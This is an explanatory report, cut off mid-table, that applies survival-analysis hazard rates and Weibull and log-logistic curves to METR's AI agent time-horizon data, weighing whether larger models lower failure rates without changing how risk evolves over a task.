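# Do AI agents become more reliable through scale, or through training that lowers the risk of failure as a task goes on?

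## What is a hazard rate, and how does it describe an AI agent's failures?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, without a person directing each step. Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. Researchers disagree about whether larger models will be enough to fix this or whether developers will have to train models differently. A reanalysis of public test results from January 2026 suggested that larger models fail less often overall, but that their risk of failure changes over the course of a task in the same way as it does for smaller models. If so, very long tasks would need training aimed at changing that pattern. The terms used in this argument come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a patient's death or a fuel pump's failure.

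### Time horizons and human time

The test results come from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. A task's human time is how long such a person needs to complete it, which METR calculates as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes 3 seconds, writing a Python script that converts data files by rules inferred from examples takes 56 minutes, and writing custom graphics-card code to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours.

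Researchers estimated the times for 21 of the original tasks instead of measuring them. METR later moved to a suite of 228 tasks. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), 29% of those tasks use an expert's estimate in place of a measured time.

Human time is how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. When an agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Many short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR considers a thousand one-hour mathematics problems to be a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

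An agent's success curve plots its success rate against human time and slopes downwards. A time horizon is the human time at which success falls to a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The horizons of the leading agents have since grown much longer. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not support measurements above 16 hours. In November it published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also calls these capabilities harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new level second-hand as about one working week.

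A 50% horizon of two hours means that a model's average success rate on two-hour tasks is about 50%, but the tasks differ a good deal, and its chance of success on a particular one may be far from 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From success to survival

In survival analysis, the survival function S(t) is the probability that something has not yet failed at time t. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed reading METR's success curve as a survival function. He measures time by how long the work would take a human instead of by the clock, so the success rate on one-hour tasks becomes the chance that an agent has not yet failed after an hour's worth of work.

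That step uses the two-hour tasks to show what happens in the second hour, which assumes that a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one. The assumption is needed because METR records only whether each run succeeded, not when a failed run went wrong, and no task in the suite comes in two lengths. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls this the prefix assumption and points out that time-horizon data cannot test it. The rest of the definitions assume it holds.

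The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Suppose 100 runs have not failed by minute 30, and two fail during the next minute. The hazard at that point is about 2% per minute, regardless of how many runs failed earlier. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in an engineering handbook from the American standards institute NIST, compares the hazard to a car's speedometer reading, which may be different a moment later.

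If the hazard is the speedometer, the cumulative hazard is the distance travelled. It is the hazard added up from the start of the task to time t; write it H(t). The link to success is short, and IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives it in one line:

S(t) = exp(−H(t)), or equivalently H(t) = −ln S(t).

A success rate of 80% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.22, a rate of 50% to 0.69, and a rate of 6% to about 2.8. The cumulative hazard can exceed one because it is not a probability. It is convenient because the cumulative hazards of independent stages add, while their success rates multiply. Two independent stages with 80% success each have a combined success rate of 64% and a combined cumulative hazard of 0.45. Halving the cumulative hazard changes the success rate to its square root, so 50% becomes 71%.

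"Failure" here means failing the task, so an agent that runs the wrong command, notices, and repairs the damage has not failed. An agent can therefore have a low hazard rate either because it makes few errors or because it corrects most of them, and the success curve alone does not show which.

### Ord's constant hazard

The simplest possible assumption is that the hazard never changes. Ord's reason for taking it seriously was a picture of what a long task is: a chain of subtasks, each of which the agent must get right. If the subtasks are equally long and the agent has the same independent chance of failing at each, the probability of finishing is the product of the separate probabilities,

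Pr(task) = Pr(subtask 1) × Pr(subtask 2) × … × Pr(subtask N),

and success decays exponentially with length. Engineers use the same rule for a machine that needs all its parts: NIST multiplies the reliabilities of the components. Ord adds that the chain need not divide into equal links. It is enough that the chance of getting through a stretch depends only on its total human time, so that one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute ones, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty of one minute.

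An exponential curve has a half-life, which is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a hazard of about 1.2% per minute throughout the task, so its chance of surviving another hour is always 50%. This explains why an agent with a 50% horizon of one day is less likely to complete two days' work, even if the second day is no harder than the first. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday, because doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success.

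It also fixes the distance between horizons. The 80% horizon must be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, since three stretches at 80% each come to 51%. The 90% horizon is about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by ten. At the doubling time METR had then measured, seven months, Ord calculated that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about four years after. (At the 3.6 months that Faisal reports for November 2026, the same arithmetic gives roughly six months and just under two years.)

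In all the figures cited here, the 80% horizon is shorter than the one-third rule predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord judged this close enough to the rule, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that their models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and GPT-5's was five and a half times shorter. These results should not count as independent confirmations, because METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve with two parameters. In a note on the limits of its method, METR warns that better results on tasks at the 20% horizon can lower the reported 80% horizon.

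Ord found that exponential curves fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curves, better for some models and worse for others, while using one parameter instead of two. He ran no formal comparison and called for one. He also noticed that the human professionals did not fit a constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes, or the human curve may just combine stronger and weaker people, since a mixture of exponential curves falls more slowly than a single one. In a footnote, he raises the same possibility for tasks of mixed difficulty.

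Nine months later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord replaced the constant hazard rate with a curve that has one more parameter.

### Two curves that let the hazard change

That curve is the Weibull, a standard tool for lifetimes:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The Weibull model's cumulative hazard is (t/s)^κ. A larger characteristic time s means fewer failures at every task length, and the success rate at t = s is 37% for any κ. The shape parameter κ (kappa) determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. At κ = 1 the hazard rate is constant, and the curve is Ord's exponential. Above 1 it rises, as in a machine that wears out. Below 1 it falls, as in the first weeks of a new product's life, when the defective units fail and the sound ones remain.

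How fast it falls follows from the formula for the hazard, (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1). Doubling the elapsed time multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ−1), and s has no influence on that factor. At κ = 0.6 the factor is 0.76, so each doubling cuts the hazard by about 24%. At κ = 0.37 it is 0.65, a cut of about 35%. Over the six doublings from minute 1 to minute 64, the hazard drops to about a fifth of its starting value in the first case and to about 7% in the second. (These two values are not arbitrary: Ord cites about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.)

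METR itself fits a different curve, which statisticians call log-logistic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon and β (beta) is the slope. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so doubling the human time t divides the odds by 2^β. METR took this form from psychometric testing, where the horizontal axis is the difficulty of a test item and the curve is not interpreted as a survival curve. Zhao notes that the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β) on this curve. A factor of four between them means β = 1, and a factor of six means β is about 0.77.

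METR's fit, treated as a survival curve, also implies a hazard that eventually falls, so a declining fitted hazard is not unique to the Weibull curve. The cumulative hazard of METR's fit is ln(1 + (t/h)^β). If β is 1 or less, the hazard falls from the start. If β is above 1, the hazard rises and then falls, which no Weibull curve can do. In both cases, the hazard far beyond the horizon is close to β/t, so doubling the elapsed time roughly halves it.

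The log-logistic and Weibull families are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range but differ more at the ends. With a 50% horizon of one hour, a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8 has an 80% horizon of about 11 minutes and a 25% success rate on four-hour tasks. For a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, the figures are about 9 minutes and 20%. Ord reports that the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the log-logistic fit does, and that the data do not support one over the other. He leans slightly towards the Weibull because it was the more plausible candidate beforehand.

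### One horizon, three shapes

If the 50% horizon is fixed at one hour, only κ changes the Weibull curve, which is S(t) = 2^(−(t/60)^κ) with t in minutes. An 80% success rate requires (t/60)^κ = 0.32, so the 80% horizon is 60 × 0.32^(1/κ) minutes. For a four-hour task, (t/60)^κ equals 4^κ, which is 4, 2.3 and 1.7 for the three shapes below.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic time s | 87 minutes | 111 minutes | 162 minutes |
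| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Success on five-minute tasks | 94% | 86% | 76% |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success on sixteen-hour tasks | under 0.01% | 3% | 14% |

All three curves pass through the same point at one hour. On longer tasks, the agent with the lowest κ does better, succeeding five times as often as the constant-hazard agent on four-hour tasks. On shorter tasks it does worse, failing nearly one five-minute task in four, while the constant-hazard agent fails one in eighteen. So lowering κ does not by itself make an agent better. Ord makes the same point about humans and agents, that at equal 50% horizons the humans would do better on really long tasks and worse on really short ones. The constant-hazard agent is the better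 choice for hundreds of small jobs that nobody will check, while the agent with the lowest κ is better for a two-day project if the user can make several attempts and recognise a good result.

The figure of 0.04 seconds in the 99% row is implausibly short because the Weibull hazard grows without limit as t approaches zero when κ is below 1. METR's shortest tasks take about a second, so the figure is an extrapolation well outside the data. Even for tasks of ordinary length, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time, with well under 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. No such suite existed when METR made this estimate.

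### Telling a lower base rate from a different shape

A lower κ can be good or bad, so this report judges whether an agent has become more reliable late in a task by comparing its cumulative hazard at several task lengths. A change in s multiplies the cumulative hazard by the same factor at every length, while a change in shape cuts it more at some lengths than at others and may raise it at some.

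Doubling s, for example, divides the cumulative hazard by 2^κ on both five-minute and sixteen-hour tasks. Moving from κ = 1 to κ = 0.6 in the table cuts it by 43% at four hours and by 67% at sixteen, doesn't change it at one hour, and makes it 2.7 times larger at five minutes. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the cumulative hazard of a Weibull curve is a straight line with slope κ. Changing s moves the line up or down, and changing κ changes its slope. Engineers who test parts under heavy stress check whether the lines from different tests are parallel, as they are when stress speeds up the failure process without otherwise changing it. NIST states that the shape parameter stays the same in that case.

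An agent with a constant hazard and a one-hour horizon succeeds on 89% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. If a successor has half the cumulative hazard at every length, those rates rise to 94%, 71% and 25%. Only the base rate has changed. A different successor might still succeed on 89% of ten-minute tasks but reach 71% at one hour. Its κ would have dropped from 1 to about 0.61, and it would succeed on 44% of four-hour tasks. A test using only one-hour tasks could not distinguish the two successors. The January 2026 claim is that building larger models has produced successors of the first kind, and that getting the second kind requires a different sort of training.

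When survival follows a Weibull curve, dividing the hazard by some factor at all times multiplies every horizon by that factor raised to the power 1/κ. At κ = 0.6, for example, halving the hazard makes every horizon about 3.2 times longer. Ord states in the web version of *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that lowering the hazard by some factor lengthens every horizon by that same factor, whatever the survival curve. This common shortcut is right for a constant hazard (κ = 1) but not for other values of κ, though Ord is still right that the horizons all grow by the same proportion.

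On METR's log-logistic curve, doubling the horizon h also doubles every other horizon, but it changes the odds of failure, not the cumulative hazard, by the same factor at every task length. With β = 1 and h going from one hour to two, the cumulative hazard falls by about half on the shortest tasks and by only 22% on sixteen-hour ones. An improvement that is even across task lengths on METR's curve would therefore look concentrated on short tasks if measured by cumulative hazard, as with the Weibull curve.

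## What is the evidence that larger models lower the failure rate but not its change over time?

The claim goes back to one blog post, which Gus Hamilton published on 23 January 2026 and updated on 3 February, after METR released new data that included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He tested no agents himself, but METR puts the raw results of its test runs online, so anyone can fit a different curve to them. Zhao counts 41,629 runs on METR's older task suite and 24,008 on the newer one.

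Hamilton accepted Ord's idea of treating a success curve as a survival curve, but he found a constant hazard implausible. He fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard vary, to each model's results, and fitted METR's log-logistic curve for comparison. To choose between them he used the Bayesian information criterion, which combines closeness of fit with a penalty for each extra parameter. Both curves have two parameters, so only closeness of fit affects the comparison. He then checked the estimates with a hierarchical Bayesian model. Such models usually treat the values for individual agents as draws from one shared distribution, which steadies the estimates for agents with few informative results but also pulls the agents' values towards each other.

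The shape parameter κ was below 1 for every model and for METR's human testers, so the fitted hazard falls as tasks get longer. It was about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. The base rate improved by orders of magnitude from the oldest models to the newest, but κ did not correlate with model size. After the February update, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same base rate as humans, but their κ was still higher.

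Hamilton introduces this argument with Peto's paradox, a puzzle from cancer biology named after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a human and lives longer. If each cell carried the same risk, whales would die of cancer before they reached maturity, but they don't. Large, long-lived animals probably evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells. Hamilton compares a model's size to body mass and a task's length to lifespan, and he worries that models are growing without acquiring similar protection against errors.

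The comparison fits Hamilton's finding less well than it seems. Peto's paradox is about how much cancer different species get, not how an animal's risk changes as it ages (in humans it mostly rises). A whale whose cells turn cancerous a thousandth as often has a lower base rate, which is the improvement Hamilton thinks larger models already make.

His argument doesn't depend on the whale, though. It runs roughly as follows:

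1. A Weibull curve describes the agents' results about as well as METR's own curve does.
2. Every agent's κ is below 1, so agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.
3. The human κ is lower still, so people's risk of failure drops faster.
4. Larger models have a much lower base rate than smaller ones, but about the same κ.
5. Making models larger will therefore go on lowering the base rate without changing κ.
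6. To do well on very long tasks, agents will need training that lowers their hazard over the course of a task.

Hamilton warned that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, that the risk of overfitting was high, and that the fits for early models were weak because those models failed almost at once. METR (2026) similarly complained that many of its readers overstated the precision of time horizons.

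### Does the fitted hazard really fall?

On 4 February, Ord wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because the Weibull family includes the constant-hazard curve as a special case and so can never fit worse.

Whether a result is significant depends on the width of the error bars. Hamilton calculated his by resampling individual results, and got similar ones by resampling tasks. METR resamples whole families of similar tasks first, because an agent that fails one task in a family will often fail the others. The 228 tasks in the newer suite come from only 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian say the assumption that all runs are independent is certainly wrong, but that the fitted curves may still be right. So Hamilton's best estimates of κ could be sound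 even if his error bars are too narrow.

Errors in the task lengths are a bigger worry because they bias κ downward. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of people's individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where METR had to estimate the length, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. If some supposed half-hour tasks really take two hours, and some supposed two-hour tasks take half an hour, then more failures appear among the tasks labelled short and more successes among those labelled long. This flattens the success curve, which lowers κ.

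METR roughly estimated that without this noise, the leading models' 50% horizons would be about 30% shorter and their 80% horizons about 20% longer. For an agent whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, these corrections would raise the ratio to about a third, which is the ratio expected under a constant hazard. METR stresses that the corrections are very uncertain and can't rule out that the noise has no effect on either horizon. Still, a measurement error of plausible size could account for much of the gap between κ = 0.6 or 0.7 and κ = 1.

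Failures on trivial tasks also lower κ. METR noticed that language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. To test how much this matters, it changed the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into passes, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The fitted curve became steeper because a few odd failures on easy tasks were no longer flattening it.

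That experiment used METR's log-logistic curve, but the Weibull curve has the same weakness. An agent might fail 5% of all tasks at the outset, whatever their length, perhaps because it misreads the instructions, and then have a constant hazard with a half-life of one hour. Its cumulative hazard would be 0.063 on one-minute tasks and 0.744 on one-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has κ = 0.60, close to Ord's typical value for AI agents. (If the agent fails 1% of tasks at the outset, κ is 0.85.) This agent's hazard falls only once, right at the start, and is the same in the tenth hour as in the second.

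So κ below 1 is a fair description of the success curves, but it is weak evidence that agents get steadily better as they work. Zhao also objects that differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can produce a κ below 1 even if no agent's hazard ever falls.

### Size or capability?

Developers rarely publish how many parameters their leading models have, and METR's results don't include it. The table that Nguyen and Fithian built from METR's public data records the AI, the task, the run, the outcome and the task's human time. They add release dates for plotting, but not model size. Hamilton's chart for this part of his argument plots the fitted values against each model's accuracy, so his "larger" models are the ones that succeed more often.

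When accuracy is used in place of size, the link with a better base rate is close to automatic. A model that passes more of the tasks has a lower cumulative hazard by definition, so its fitted base rate will nearly always be better too, whatever its size. That κ doesn't vary with accuracy is a real finding, but it is about capability rather than size.

Capable models differ from weak ones in much more than size. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's original paper, attributes the growth in horizons to better logical reasoning, better tool use, and greater reliability and self-awareness during tasks. Any of these could come from changes in training, so comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 can't isolate the effect of size. Only a comparison of models that share a training recipe and differ in size could do that.

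METR's March note gives some support to the finding that κ stays the same. METR compared several kinds of curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. Predictions were best when all the models shared a single slope, β, instead of each having its own. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with a broader set of tests, in which the shared slope beat METR's standard method on all but one of 12 measures. If newer models had clearly different success curves, a shared slope should have predicted worse.

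But METR's explanation is that fitting a separate slope for each model adds more noise than it is worth, so the slopes could still differ by amounts too small to detect in the data. A weak model passes only the shortest tasks, so almost all the information about its curve comes from a narrow range of lengths. For GPT-2, Zhao had only 66 very short tasks from five families, and he excluded its estimates from all his counts. Opus 4.6 has the opposite problem. It is so close to the limit of METR's suite that its estimated horizon depends largely on the choice of curve. Estimates of κ this noisy will show little correlation with other variables, including model size.

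The spread in κ that Hamilton found is also sizable. If two agents both have a 50% horizon of one hour, the one with κ = 0.6 would succeed on 20% of four-hour tasks and the one with κ = 0.9 on 9%. These two κ values are further apart than 0.6 is from the human value of 0.37. Ord describes the agents' values as clustered around 0.6 with little change over the years, which makes them sound more uniform than Hamilton's range for the leading models. Together, these results show little more than that κ has no detectable trend.

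### The puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

In the fit, Claude Opus 4.5 had a base rate like a human's and a κ like any other agent's. Ord, who had seen Hamilton's preliminary results before METR added this model, had been quite sure that its κ would be closer to a human's than the other models' were. It had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which is the pattern that a lower κ produces. His only explanation for the result was that there isn't much data on any one model.

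A month later, on 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that probably explains part of the puzzle. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For strong models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon, which is the pattern Ord had noticed. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Hamilton had fitted his own curves to the raw results, so his κ may not have been distorted in the same way.

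In later fits by Zhao, where any such penalty is too small to matter, Opus 4.5 does not look unusual. On the newer suite, its slope implies an 80% horizon that is 18% of its 50% horizon, and GPT-5's slope implies 17%. On the older suite, the figures are 25% for Opus 4.5 and 29% for GPT-5. Switching suites changed each model's ratio by more than the two models differ on either suite. This makes it hard to treat the shape of the curve as a property of the agent, because it evidently also depends on which tasks METR included.

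### What the human value means

Hamilton's figure for humans, κ = 0.37, agrees with the success rates that Ord noticed in 2025. A Weibull curve with this κ and a 50% success rate at an hour and a half gives 22% at twelve hours, close to the actual rate.

The same curve has a characteristic time s of about four hours. An agent with that s and κ = 0.6 would have a 50% horizon of 2 hours 11 minutes, close to the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR first reported for GPT-5. This makes it easier to see what Hamilton means when he finds that GPT-5 matches humans on the base rate but not on κ. The two curves cross at s, where both the agent and the humans succeed 37% of the time:

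| Length of task | Agent, κ = 0.6 | Humans, κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 78% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 37% | 37% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 19% |
| 40 hours | 2% | 10% |

On these numbers, the agent already does better than METR's testers on tasks shorter than four hours, the crossing point beyond which humans do better. If κ stays at 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans, doubling the agent's s makes the crossing point about six times as long, because the two curves meet at a shallow angle. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, uses this crossing point as an alternative measure of progress, with logistic curves for both humans and models. By that measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. So even if humans keep a lower κ, agents could overtake them on longer and longer tasks through improvements in the base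 rate alone.

The human curve is also the least certain in the comparison. According to the same post, METR has generally played down its data on human reliability. The curve may also be flatter because it pools people of different ability, as Ord had pointed out. And METR uses an expert's estimate of a task's length when too few people succeeded at it, so the lengths are least certain for the tasks humans find hardest. Any of these problems could make the human κ look lower than it would be for one competent programmer doing all the tasks.

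### The disagreement over 99% horizons

Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve on 14 language models. Each curve fitted better for seven of them, though the log-logistic fitted slightly better in the hierarchical model. In METR's March comparison, the Weibull curve predicted held-out tasks about as well as the log-logistic. The curves nearly coincide at success rates between about 20% and 80%, where most of the information is.

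At high reliability they separate, and Ord considers the twentyfold gap between their 99% horizons crucial because much useful work requires that level of reliability. The size of the gap depends heavily on κ, however. Zhao's fit for GPT-5 on the older suite has a 50% horizon of 121 minutes and a slope of 1.11. Here it is next to three Weibull curves with the same 50% horizon:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
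|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, β = 1.11 | 35 minutes | 1 minute 56 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 34 minutes | 1 minute 6 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.75 | 27 minutes | 26 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds |

Ord's factor of twenty appears in the bottom row, where the curves' 80% horizons already differ by a factor of two. When the curves match at both 50% and 80%, as they nearly do in the row for κ = 0.9, the Weibull 99% horizon is roughly half the log-logistic one. A twentyfold gap requires fits that already differ well before 99%, so it is not a general rule for converting one curve's horizon into the other's.

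Hamilton seems right that real systems always have some background rate of random error, and the odd failures that METR found on easy tasks support him. He preferred the Weibull curve partly because he thought METR's curve made such failures almost impossible. But the Weibull curve has no background rate either. On very short tasks, the failure rate is close to (t/h)^β on METR's curve and (t/s)^κ on the Weibull. Both approach zero as t does, the Weibull more slowly because κ is usually smaller than β. METR also tried a logistic curve with its success rate capped at 99.5%, and it predicted about as well as the others. An agent that fails more than 1% of tasks, however short they are, has no 99% horizon.

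More data on easy tasks would help, but Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around one in ten thousand would require more than 10,000 tasks, ideally unrelated ones. Even then, results on easy tasks might not be a good guide to long ones, since the two differ in kind. He concluded that people should be agnostic about how agents will do far from the middle of the range.

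### Would a lower κ be worth training for?

Hamilton proposes that developers train models so that their risk of failure falls as a task goes on, as it does for humans, instead of relying on larger models to lower that risk throughout the task. His numbers allow a rough estimate of the benefit.

An agent with κ = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, like that of Opus 4.6, would succeed about 4% of the time on a task that would take a person a working month (160 hours). Lowering κ to the human value of 0.37 with s unchanged would raise that to 12%, and doubling s with κ unchanged would raise it to 11%. Closing the gap in κ between agents and humans would therefore help about as much on month-long tasks as doubling the horizon once. But it would make the agent worse at one-hour tasks, reducing its success rate from 86% to 73%, while doubling s would raise it to 90%.

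A lower κ helps more on longer tasks. On a task of a working year (2,000 hours), the human κ would help as much as about two and a half doublings of the 50% horizon, though the success rate would still be only about half a percent. A lower κ would also matter more if the base failure rate stopped falling, which hasn't happened so far. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is about 180 times as long. With κ fixed at 0.6, that increase corresponds to a cumulative hazard about 22 times lower at every task length.

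Hamilton's remedy also doesn't follow from his finding. He infers from the flat κ that scale doesn't change the shape of the curve and that a different kind of training is needed. But developers changed their training methods while they were making models larger. GPT-5, unlike GPT-4, learned through reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. If κ did stay the same from the older models to GPT-5, that training didn't change it either. Hamilton's results include no model whose training lowered κ, and their only evidence that a much lower value is possible comes from the human testers.

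## Has the shape of the success curve changed between generations of models?

Hamilton found no trend in κ, but his estimates for individual models were too noisy to rule one out. METR's slope β provides another way to check whether the curve's shape has changed. If β has stayed the same across generations, each new model's success curve is the old one shifted towards longer tasks on a logarithmic time scale. A constant κ would mean the same for Weibull curves, and Hamilton's argument depends on this pattern. If β has fallen, the newer curves are flatter. Relative to their 50% horizons, newer models would then be better at long tasks and worse at short ones, and something in how developers build models would already have changed the shape.

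The evidence conflicts. Curves that share one slope across all models predict unseen results better than curves with a separate slope for each. But the models with the longest horizons have the flattest fitted curves.

### How two horizons give a slope

On METR's curve, the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon times 4^(−1/β), so 1/β = log₄(50% horizon / 80% horizon).

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, using its original task suite. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Dividing 289 by 27 gives 10.7, and

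1/β = ln 10.7 / ln 4 = 1.71, so β = 0.58.

GPT-5's first published horizons, 25 minutes at 80% success and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, give a slope of β = 0.81. An agent with this slope succeeds on 25% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon and on 90% of tasks a sixteenth as long. An agent with the first, shallower slope succeeds on 31% and 83%.

In METR's analysis, Opus 4.5 appeared to have an unusually flat success curve. Zhao fitted the same kind of curve to METR's public results on the same suite and got β = 1.0 and a 50% horizon of only 2 hours 12 minutes. METR's mistaken penalty on steep slopes explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by at most 20%. Zhao also left out runs that ended in fatal errors and tasks with only one run, and used a pipeline that differs from METR's in other ways. Both analyses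 look reasonable, but their estimates of β for this one model differ by more than most models differ from each other.

### Why a shared slope predicts better

METR found that its old penalty pulled every model's slope towards zero for no good reason, so it tried pulling each slope towards the average instead. Predictions on held-out task families kept improving as the pull got stronger. METR therefore used the strongest possible pull, which gives all the models the same slope.

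Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AIs. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, predicted the results on each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in four ways. Two of the scores measure how well the whole curve fits, and the other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gives the 12 measures mentioned earlier. Separate slopes predicted better on only one measure, the test of the 50% horizon with every task counted equally.

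A shared slope can predict better than separate slopes even if the models' true slopes differ. Suppose the true slopes typically lie 0.1 away from an average of 0.85, and each model's slope is estimated with a standard error of 0.15. Using each model's own estimate gives an average squared error of 0.15², or 0.0225. Using the average slope for every model gives 0.1², or 0.01, plus a little for error in the average itself, which is small because all 26 models contribute to it.

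In this made-up example, moving each model's estimated slope about 70% of the way to the average would give the best predictions. METR's procedure effectively tried such partial moves, and none predicted better than using the average slope for every model. This is better evidence for a common shape than comparing only shared and separate slopes, because if the models really differed, a partial move would normally predict best. With only about 80 task families, though, the scores may be too noisy to show how far the slopes should move.

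A fairly large change in slope could also go unnoticed. On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 22% of the time and one with β = 0.65 succeeds 29%. Telling those two rates apart would take hundreds of unrelated tasks of that length.

METR has also observed that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, as they should if the slope is constant. But a fall in β from 0.9 to 0.65 would be hard to see on a chart of those trends. It would lower the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.8, less than one doubling, while the 50% horizon doubled about seven and a half times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6.

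These tests also provide little evidence about the newest models in particular. Nguyen and Fithian report the comparison between shared and separate slopes only for all 26 AIs together, and that comparison could easily favor a shared slope even if two or three models had truly flatter curves.

### Signs of flattening

The forum post that compared agents with METR's human testers also reports a regression of each model's slope on its release date, leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Newer models tended to have flatter curves, but release date explained only about 30% of the variation in slope, even among OpenAI's models alone. The trend for OpenAI's models just reached statistical significance (p of about 0.04 in a one-sided test for flattening). The trend across all companies became significant only after Opus 4.5 was added.

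A reader replied that OpenAI's horizons showed no consistent trend. The 50% horizon was 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-4 and 5.4 times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out more than two and a half years later. Both ratios imply a β of about 0.8. GPT-3.5, the oldest model on the reader's list, was the outlier, with a ratio of 3.5 and therefore a much steeper curve. The slopes of such weak models are too noisy to establish a trend. The result across companies depends on a newer model, Opus 4.5, whose β is 0.58 in METR's first fit and 1.0 in Zhao's.

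The same post shows how fragile conclusions from slopes can be. With METR's first fit, Opus 4.5's curve was almost parallel to the human curve, so the two crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's curve crossed the human curve at 440 minutes. The author did not take the larger figure literally, and calculated that Opus 4.5's crossing point would have been 36 minutes if human testers had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%.

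Better evidence of flattening comes from Zhao's fits to METR's newer suite. Zhao gives 1/β for the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, from which the last two columns follow:

| Model | 50% horizon | β | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 1 h 40 min | 0.87 | 20% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 h 40 min | 0.95 | 23% |
| o3 | 3 h 8 min | 0.90 | 22% |
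| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 h 38 min | 1.01 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 4 h 1 min | 0.79 | 17% |
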